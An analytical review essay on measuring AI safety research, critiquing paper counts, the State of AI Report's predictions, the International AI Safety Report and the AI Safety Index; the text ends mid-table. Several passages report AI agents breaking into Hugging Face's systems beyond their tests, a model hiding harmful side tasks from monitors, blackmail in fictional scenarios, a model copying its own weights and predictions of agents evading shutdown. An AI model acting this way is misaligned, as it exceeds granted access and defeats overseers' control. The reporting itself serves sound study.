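As in earlier editions, HAI counts papers on responsible AI at six conferences. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI cover AI in general, while FAccT and AIES focus on its ethical and social effects. The total rose 19%, from 1,278 papers in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025.

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 521 | 641 | +23% |
| Fairness and bias | 408 | 462 | +13% |
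| Transparency and explainability | 355 | 405 | +14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 186 | 248 | +33% |

The topics add up to more than the total because a paper can belong to several.

The annual number of responsible AI papers has more than quadrupled since 2019, but the conferences have grown as well. Responsible AI makes up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences, a share that HAI describes as flat since 2019.

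HAI's staff find the papers by searching the conference websites for keywords. They check papers that match the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", by hand, and a language model judges from the titles and abstracts whether the rest belong. HAI's appendix lists the keywords. Those for security and safety include "safety", "red teaming" and "adversarial attack", but also "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis". The list doesn't include "alignment", "deception" or "existential risk".

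The count of 641 papers could therefore overstate or understate the amount of research on catastrophic risk. It could include a paper about detecting credit card fraud, but might leave out one about AI systems that deceive their developers if that paper used none of the listed words. Research on how models work internally, which many safety researchers consider important, would probably appear under transparency. Counts of safety papers based on narrower definitions have produced very different totals.

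One result also raises doubts about the data. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of responsible AI papers from the United States fell from 788 to 394, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. That lead built up over years, though, so it doesn't explain why American output would halve in a single year. A change in how the staff assigned papers to countries seems at least as likely an explanation.

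The count also misses work that companies don't publish at these conferences. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researchers' documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of the company's research categories. OpenAI attributes this to hiring and to existing staff moving into safety work. But its researchers also use coding agents that cut some work from several days to one, so the number of people working on safety may have grown by much less than 77%.

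## The State of AI Report: an investor's annual review with graded predictions

Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. It is a long slide deck on AI research, industry, politics and safety, and each edition makes predictions that the next one grades. Its figures on how few people work on AI safety are weaker evidence than they seem, and so is its forecasting record as a test of how well a knowledgeable observer can foresee AI progress.

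### How Benaich chooses the material

Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 100 start-ups, co-wrote Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* until 2022. The deck had 114 pages that year and 313 in 2025, according to the report's archive. The newest edition came out on 8 October 2026.

Hogarth and Benaich (2021) describe their slide deck, *State of AI Report*, as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen" and thank 14 outside reviewers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Reviewers can catch mistakes, but the report is still a selection rather than a measurement. Stanford's staff, by contrast, count papers on responsible AI by searching the same six conferences each year, so a higher count means that more papers matched their search. If Benaich gives a subject more slides, the subject may have grown or he may have become more interested in it.

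A selected example can still disprove a general claim. One documented case of AI agents breaking into a real company's systems shows that this can happen, though not how often it does.

*State of AI Report* (Benaich) describes itself as independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but Air Street Capital makes its money by investing in AI companies. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) argues that robotics is close to a breakthrough and names four relevant Air Street investments: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. It then describes promising results from two of them, including Odyssey, whose results come from its own experiments. Naming the investments next to the claim at least lets readers discount it. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review from the previous year, noted that Benaich had acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

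An investor in AI has an obvious reason to exaggerate commercial progress. It is harder to guess how the firm's investments affect the report's safety coverage, because alarming stories could hurt some of the companies it invests in and help others, such as those in security.

### How the safety coverage grew

In the 2021 report, safety took up five of 188 slides, less than 3%, in the politics section. Another six slides covered "AI governance", mostly new labs and who controls them, and counting them would raise the share to 6%. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) gave safety its own section for the first time. That section filled a little over a tenth of a much shorter deck.

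That section mixed early warnings from Alan Turing and others with survey results, funding figures and explanations of research methods. One slide cites AI Impacts' 2022 survey for the figure that 69% of machine learning researchers want safety to get more priority. Because the slide repeats the survey's figure, it isn't independent evidence.

By 2025 the focus had moved to experiments, such as tests of whether models hide unwanted actions. The 2026 edition also covers serious incidents. In one, agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, which ran with some safeguards reduced, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The research organisations METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving unintentionally impossible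 tasks.

Benaich also describes experiments on preventing such behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at hiding harmful side tasks from monitors that saw only its written reasoning, but it almost never fooled monitors that also saw its actions. Anthropic cut a model's rate of blackmail in fictional scenarios from 65% to 19% by training it on documents explaining the company's principles and on stories illustrating them.

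These results are some evidence of how dangerous current systems are and which precautions work, but they don't show how much safety research exists. People have used the figures in older editions for that.

### What the staffing slides counted

The figures for 2021 and 2022 look like a series, but they cover different people.

| Where the figure appears | Figure | Who it covers | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
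| 2021 staffing slide | Fewer than 100 | Researchers on long-term alignment at seven leading organisations, both companies and academic labs | The team's own research |
| 2021 executive summary | Fewer than 50 | Full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs | None |
| 2022 staffing slide | About 300 | Everyone doing full-time AI safety research | 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation |
| 2022 launch post | About 300 | Safety researchers "at large AI labs" | None |

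The two figures from 2021 could both be right, since the smaller one may leave out academic labs and part-time researchers. But the slide doesn't explain how the team decided who worked on alignment, and it excludes safety work on nearer-term problems. The deck also ranks organisations by the share of their staff who work on alignment, with Anthropic first at 42%. Anthropic was then a new company, so a high share could still mean few people.

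A slide in the State of AI Report (2022) estimates that there are 300 safety researchers in the whole field. In their launch post, Benaich and Hogarth mistakenly placed all 300 at large AI labs and compared them with the previous year's "under 100". The comparison suggests that the labs tripled their safety staff in a year, although the two counts came from different sources and the second covered far more employers. The labs may well have hired more safety researchers, but these figures can't show it.

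In July 2026 Benaich still incorrectly gave the 2022 figure as about 300 researchers at large AI labs, on a page written for language models to read. Chatbots that draw on that page could repeat the error.

The 2022 slide calls safety "extremely neglected" because far more researchers work in AI as a whole. Its notes include a script that collects distinct names from the websites of big AI conferences. If the slide counts AI researchers this way, it compares people who work on safety full time with anyone who co-authored a single conference paper. That exaggerates the gap, though correcting for it probably wouldn't close the gap.

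The next slide makes a similar comparison for money and counts investment in Anthropic as safety funding. This makes safety look better funded than it was, because Anthropic does safety research but also builds some of the most capable AI models. The 2025 edition used a narrower category, outside safety organisations. According to *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (yfgit2012, 2025), their budgets came to $133.4 million, less than AI labs spend in a day. If those are annual budgets, the labs would have to spend at least $49 billion a year in total. Whether they spent that much depends on which companies count as labs and whether building data centres counts as their spending.

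### The predictions for 2026

The State of AI Report (2026) says each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The next edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition.

The table shortens the ten predictions from October 2025 and the verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

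| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A major lab returns to open models to win over the US government | Hit | Poolside and NVIDIA released models |
| A Chinese lab takes the lead on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 led a ranking for web development |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | No broad agreement that the discoveries were significant |
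| An AI-driven attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | Partial | The Security Council discussed AI, but not because of an attack |
| A film made with AI wins praise and causes a backlash | Partial | Backlash, but no clear sign of wide acclaim |
| Opposition to data centres sways US elections | Partial | Opposition grew, but the elections were still to come |
| The Supreme Court strikes down a Trump order banning state AI laws | Partial | An order, but no such ruling |
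| AI agents make over 5% of a big retailer's online sales, and advertising for them reaches $5 billion | Miss | No evidence of either |
| A game generated in real time is the most watched on Twitch | Miss | Conventional games led |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | No country adopted one |

Two hits out of ten is the lowest rate since the series began. Counting each of the five partial hits as half a point raises the score to 45%, but three of those predictions combined two events, only one of which had clearly happened. Benaich graded the prediction about elections in October, before the November midterms, so it should have stayed open.

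The first hit is debatable too. The prediction was about a major lab's motive, but the verdict cites releases by Poolside and NVIDIA, and Reflection's commitment to open models, without showing that any of these companies wanted to please the government.

### The record since 2018

The team has graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The team acknowledges that grading involves judgment and publishes its reasons so that readers can disagree. Several of those reasons do invite disagreement:

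- In 2021 the prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the record of 90.88% on the ImageNet test with a tenth of the parameters. The model behind the "hit" scored 89.53% with about a fifth.
- In 2022 it was that dedicated alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million. The team counted Anthropic's funding round of up to $4 billion.
- In 2023 it was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The team cited a song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
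- Also in 2023, it was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The next edition broadened this to "acquires or builds" and recorded a hit, although the team says it never edits the original wording.

Without these four hits, the rate would be 42%. The stated reason for one of the partials is "Not yet, but there's still time."

Even with stricter grading, the hit rate wouldn't be a good measure of skill, because Benaich doesn't say how likely he thinks each prediction is. A 48% hit rate would be almost exactly right if he gave each prediction an even chance, but very poor if he was 90% sure of each. If he stated probabilities, anyone could calculate a Brier score for his predictions, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its panel.

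The rate also depends on how hard the predictions are. The team says most of them concern unusual events, but some of the correct predictions only required things to stay much as they were: self-driving cars remained largely in development, rivals did not weaken NVIDIA's position, and countries made little progress on global AI governance.

One outside check on the predictions' difficulty is Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020). Its 31 forecasters gave a median of about four out of eight, and five were judged true. So outsiders gave the predictions roughly even odds of being judged true by the report's own authors. Eight coin tosses give five or more heads 36% of the time, so one more correct prediction than the forecasters expected is little evidence of skill.

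The scores by subject are even less reliable. For the editions up to 2024, the team reports 75% for industry and 38% for geopolitics, counting partly correct predictions as half. The geopolitics score covers only four predictions, so one different verdict could move it by 25 points.

The team says its failed predictions are more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the US and China, which happened a few years later. The format makes this pattern almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that AI developments usually take longer than informed people expect. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early or wrong altogether. A breakthrough that nobody predicted never appears on the scorecard, so the record can't show how often Benaich underestimated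 AI.

### What Benaich expects by late 2027

Three of the nine new predictions are about safety, compared with four of the 69 graded so far. One is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep running after its operators shut down the original. Another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a leading lab's closed model. Both describe specific events, although a company might keep such a theft secret.

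The State of AI Report also predicts that an autonomous AI team, choosing its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models given equal time and computing power. This prediction bears more directly on the pace of progress, but Benaich would still have to decide what counts as winning, because one group could produce a better model and the other a more useful idea.

The last prediction is just "AGI 2027". The summit attendees' date of 2033 and the monthly panel's date of 2050 both came with detailed definitions, but this prediction has no definition or threshold, so it could be graded as right or wrong. The Hong Kong news site etnet nevertheless reported it as a confident forecast of AI beyond broad human intelligence, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (2026).

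### The practitioner survey

In 2025 Benaich added a survey of people who work with AI. More than 1,200 responded, of whom 95% used AI at work or at home and 92% said it had made them more productive. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, objects that the survey was small and open to anyone, and that the 95% figure obviously doesn't hold for professionals in general.

The problem with the 95% figure is self-selection, because AI enthusiasts are more likely to answer an open survey. The sample is large enough, since a random sample of 1,200 would put the true figure within about one percentage point of 95%. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) describes the respondents as highly educated and geographically concentrated, and says the results don't apply to the whole population.

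The productivity figure is also less reliable because respondents judged their own output and nobody compared them with similar people working without AI. People who tried AI and gave up on it had less reason to respond. The survey is more useful for learning what keen users pay for and what obstacles they face.

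## The International AI Safety Report and the AI Safety Index: expert review and company grades

The State of AI Report reflects what one investor finds important, but two other regular publications rely on groups of experts. The International AI Safety Report draws on more than 100 experts to describe the evidence in prose. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts give AI companies letter grades.

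### Who decides what the International AI Safety Report says

Governments started the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the report.

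More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report. Specialists commented on early drafts, and then senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel reviewed the full draft. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company can veto a sentence.

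According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio, so the more than 100 experts named in it may not all agree with every claim.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to help officials with the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The second edition narrows its scope to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Its conclusions about safety therefore cover much less than the "responsible AI" chapter of Stanford's AI Index.

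### Why a yearly edition wasn't enough

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report went out of date so quickly that two shorter updates came out before the second. According to the report, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it more than triples in a year, so a yearly report is badly out of date by the time the next one appears.

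The second edition became outdated even faster. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when the best agents could manage tasks that take a person about half an hour. AI reached three-hour tasks in April 2026, while extending the trend from December 2025 would have put them around the middle of 2027.

### What the report concludes

Bengio and colleagues found that AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. They call its abilities "jagged", because the same system could solve graduate-level science problems and fail to count the objects in a picture. They expected further progress but found little agreement on how fast it would be, so they included four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD:

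| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About as capable as in 2025, and still unreliable | Larger models bring little improvement, or investment falls |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can't easily learn new skills | Existing methods improve only gradually |
| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power and methods keep improving at recent rates |
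| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | AI increasingly helps to develop better AI |

The report treats all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities. This fairly reflects the disagreement in late 2025, but it means that almost any outcome would fit the forecast. Advances in 2026 have already made the first scenario very hard to defend.

The International AI Safety Report includes some probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. In another study, experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Because the report took these forecasts from the institute, they don't add independent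 support for the institute's results.

The International AI Safety Report contains at least one inconsistency despite its many reviewers. A summary box puts the possible growth in computing power for training the largest models at 125-fold by 2030, while the main text puts it at roughly 3,000-fold. The main text assumes fivefold growth a year, which gives 125-fold after three years and about 3,000-fold after five, so the two figures may have different starting dates. Someone who quotes only one of them could be off by a factor of about 24.

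The International AI Safety Report gives a mixed assessment of safety methods. Developers had made it harder to get harmful answers out of their models, but users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Tests before release had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested. The report recommends no particular law, but it finds that several imperfect safeguards together protect better than one. It describes alignment as an open scientific problem and says methods for controlling a misaligned system are still at an early stage.

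### How the writers describe disagreement

The International AI Safety Report describes the dispute over loss of control without polling experts. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. It says that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

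Bengio and colleagues trace this dispute to three narrower questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and how much access people will give them. They also say that the systems they reviewed lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Unlike a survey median, their account shows readers which evidence could change an expert's mind.

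The International AI Safety Report is less informative about how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean one in twenty or one in two. In AI Impacts' latest survey, by comparison, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That figure has its own problems, but it shows that the worried group isn't tiny.

The same difficulty affects the report's list of things that "most experts agree" AI could and couldn't do. The report gives no count to support "most", so the phrase rests on the writers' judgment. The list said AI couldn't solve mathematical problems that require new insight, but within a year Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The list described the systems of 2025, so it may have been accurate when it appeared.

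The International AI Safety Report's passage on loss of control suggests that looking for common ground doesn't silence people with unusual views, at least at the extremes. The report's senior advisers include Stuart Russell, whose warning about advanced AI appears in AI Impacts' questionnaire, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer the questionnaire. But readers can't tell how much support each view has, since the same wording can describe a view held by one person or by half the field.

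The review process seems to keep out exaggerated claims. For example, the International AI Safety Report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. A campaigner might quote only that result, but the report adds that models couldn't reliably complete other steps needed to spread by themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

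This caution makes the report slow to cover new systems, because each claim needs published evidence and the newest systems have the least. Much of what companies know about their unreleased models can't be included. The missing numbers would be easier to fix. The writers could poll their contributors anonymously, as the Delphi study of AI risks did with its experts, and print the spread of answers beside the text.

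### The Singapore Consensus

A similar process produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July and describe it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report that concentrates on what researchers should do next.

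The first version, from 2025, covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The new version adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Its urgent topics include safety for models that anyone can download, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

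Like the surveys, the list can't show how much of this work already exists. The list also notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Funding more research wouldn't be enough to solve those problems, because developers don't have enough incentive to use it.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a more direct approach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

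- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities (6 indicators)
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use (9)
- safety frameworks, the companies' published plans for managing risks (4)
- existential safety, including strategies for controlling very advanced AI (4)
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers (4)
- information sharing (10)

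The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They worked from written standards, so they weren't ranking companies against each other. For safety frameworks, an A requires a comprehensive plan with clear thresholds and strong accountability, a C means a basic plan without clear thresholds, and an F means no credible plan. The experts could decide for themselves how much each indicator mattered within an area. The institute converts their grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them:

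overall score = (sum of the six area averages) / 6

Existential safety therefore makes up only a sixth of the overall grade.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
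| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area. The staff found no explicit strategy from any company for keeping human-level or more advanced AI under control, though Z.ai said it had an unpublished one. No company had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the others mainly because of their safety research and support for outside researchers. The institute's summary gives the highest grade in this area as C−, but the highest in its table is D+. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* incorrectly reports that all nine companies are failing in this area, when three of them barely passed.

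### What changed between editions

The first AI Safety Index, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C and the others a D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The Independent reported that in December 2025 no company scored above a D for existential safety and five got an F. The best grade for existential safety has since risen only to a D+.

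Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. If all seven experts had graded every area, raising about three of their 42 grades for OpenAI by one step would have kept it at C+. Not all of them did, so fewer might have been enough. The panel also gained a new member in 2026, and the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

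The larger falls are more likely to reflect real changes. xAI fell from fourth to seventh after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. But xAI also stopped answering the survey, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from its conduct and how much from missing information.

The documents behind the grades are better evidence of change than the grades themselves, because anyone can check them without having to trust the graders. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. By 2026, it had replaced this with a weaker promise that depends partly on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind's first safety framework said the company "would" put development on hold in certain cases, its second said a response "may involve" doing so, and the latest versions contain no such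 commitment.

They also reached different conclusions because they measured different things. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and listed this as an expansion of industry commitments. The institute's experts read what the frameworks said and concluded that commitments had weakened. Both can be accurate, since more companies can make commitments while the leading ones weaken theirs.

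### Objections to the grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its graders share its concerns. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute replies that it chose the experts for their knowledge and because they had no conflicts of interest. The experts also volunteered their time. This protects somewhat against financial bias, but it doesn't make the panel representative of AI researchers, and the choice of panel could easily affect a judgment such as "entirely inadequate".

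The institute's views also influence the indicators. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could reasonably reject that policy while taking safety seriously. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. But the effect on the grades is probably small, because these two indicators would make up about 3% of the overall score if the experts gave all ten information-sharing indicators equal weight.

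A bigger problem is that the index rewards disclosure. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and it can't verify what companies report. For example, the staff scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, with a zero wherever they found no information. Google has no public policy of this kind but described its rules in the survey and averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. Mistral says it has a formal policy but hasn't published it, didn't answer the survey, and averaged 0.5. Readers can't tell from these scores whether Mistral's policy is worse than Google's or Mistral just disclosed less.

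Rewarding disclosure is still reasonable, because outsiders can't hold a company to a policy they can't read. The institute also graded companies' records separately from their written policies, and experts marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticising it. But a low grade for a secretive company should be read as "not shown to be safe" rather than "unsafe". This distinction will matter more if companies keep publishing less, a trend that Stanford HAI also reports.

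Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and adapt, even though customers can add the safety controls they need. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told the news agency AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. His reply accounts for the missing answers but doesn't address whether the standards suit open models. Mistral's argument has some force for safeguards that depend on how customers use a model, but much less for risk assessment before release, which matters more for open models because a company can't recall them. The argument also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

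The last objection is that seven people decide the grades. The institute acknowledges that their backgrounds influence their judgments and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It publishes the evidence so that readers can form their own view, but it keeps individual grades confidential. A company's C could mean that everyone gave it a C or that the panel was split between As and Fs. Publishing the range of grades in each area would show how much the reviewers disagreed without naming anyone.

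The panel also overlaps with the other two projects. Russell grades companies for the index, advises the International AI Safety Report and is on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Tegan Maharaj, another grader, is also on that committee, as are Bengio and Tegmark. Some of the agreement among these publications that safety methods are inadequate comes from the same people repeating their opinion.

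The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and pointed out that more than half now take part. But participation hasn't grown recently. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and five of nine did in 2026.

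## Counts of safety researchers, papers and money, and what they show about neglect

Several people have tried to measure the amount of AI safety research by counting researchers, papers or funding. Estimates for 2025 range from several hundred to well over a thousand full-time staff, and from $220 million to $550 million in grants. Concluding from these numbers that safety is neglected also requires an argument about what one more person or dollar would achieve.

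### People

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many people at each do so, and adds up the results. It counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who work half-time count as one. The total was about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in other work, such as policy.

Other estimates from 2022 put the technical field at 100 or 150 people. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reworked McAleese's list and gave a 90% confidence range of 110 to 552 technical FTEs, so people using the same list could reasonably differ by a factor of five.

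McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and found about 620 technical FTEs and 489 others, or roughly 1,100 in total. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. People in the field soon pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 FTEs, put the true number at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Several Chinese groups were missing, and one organisation, Apart Research, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

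McAleese also estimated that the technical field grows by 21% a year. But the list has only one staff figure for each organisation, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year since its founding in 2010. This makes the field look too large in earlier years and its growth too slow.

The counts differ most for companies. McAleese's 2025 list gives OpenAI 25 safety staff, 15 in technical work and 10 in governance. Six months later, the columnist Parmy Olson counted about 200. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in six months, so the two counts probably include different jobs. Across four leading companies, Olson counted about 373 people, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that spending on safety staff seems negligible next to spending on more powerful systems.

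### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts papers instead. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all articles on AI. The annual number rose by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

ETO deliberately chose a broad definition, counting research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on alignment, bias, explaining a system's decisions, and robustness (coping with unusual or deliberately misleading inputs). It leaves out most research on privacy and much of the work on public policy.

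ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules that predicted those labels, and used the rules to train a program that classified the rest. Even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare category. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI papers are about safety, and a program finds 160 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. The program will count 258 safety papers, including 98 that aren't about safety. ETO acknowledges that its program produces false positives and calls its figures estimates.

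The share also depends on which countries' papers are counted. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported on an earlier version of ETO's work, in which safety again made up 2% of AI research worldwide. Among papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the figure was 5%.

A newer project covers only three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, and was 8.3% across the first two conferences of 2026.

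The project sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects, so it is possible to see what happens under a narrower definition:

| Subjects counted as safety, 2019–2026 | Papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without alignment training and adversarial robustness | 1,573 | 2.8% |
| Also without interpretability (how models work internally) | 916 | 1.6% |
| Only oversight, monitoring, control, dangerous abilities and deception | 315 | 0.6% |

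Whether the field seems to be growing can also depend on the definition. Safety's share of papers has risen 25-fold since 2019 by the language model's count, but the share in Stanford's keyword count, which also covers fairness and privacy, has stayed flat.

Companies' own publications are even harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. Its author considers the measurement accurate but its connection to what matters dubious. For example, a company that publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others has a safety share of 20%. If it keeps half of the others secret, the share rises to 33% without any new safety research.

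### Yearly reviews

Since 2023 a group of reviewers has also compiled an annual list of technical safety work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work meant to prevent future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. It leaves out misuse, policy and general tests of ability. The reviewers searched preprints, forums and social media, and spent about two hours on each entry.

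The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from 300 the year before. According to the review's *Methodology*, the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count to only 360. Most of the increase must therefore come from a more thorough search or a change in what the reviewers included, and they say they "looked harder". A person from one of the groups listed also reported that the titles of all three works in the group's entry seemed to have been invented by a language model.

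The review is more useful for showing where the field's boundaries lie. Its largest category by staff is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by rewarding or correcting its outputs. Companies use this to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 FTEs do such work "in some sense". Adding them all to McAleese's 620 technical FTEs would almost double the total, though some people may be in both groups.

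### Money

Funding estimates vary in the same way. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111.2 million in grants for research on risks from advanced AI in 2024. More than half came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. A reader who used the post and a few other sources estimated $189 million for the same year, partly by including the British government's AI taskforce and the companies' own spending.

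McAleese estimated this spending separately by multiplying the size of four companies' safety teams by the average salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. The estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese thinks the figure is probably too low because companies spend so much on computing.

For 2025, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists grants that add up to about $550 million, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and starts from a total of $220 million for the same year. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving comes from two of the foundation's funds, one of which also covers global catastrophic risks other than AI. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another.

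Not all of this money pays for research, either. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces about $764 million in individual grants from philanthropists and governments since 2005. About $326 million of that went to "field-building", such as fellowships, regranting funds and large government programmes.

### How far the totals move

| Count | Date | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2022 | Staff of listed safety organisations | 400 FTEs |
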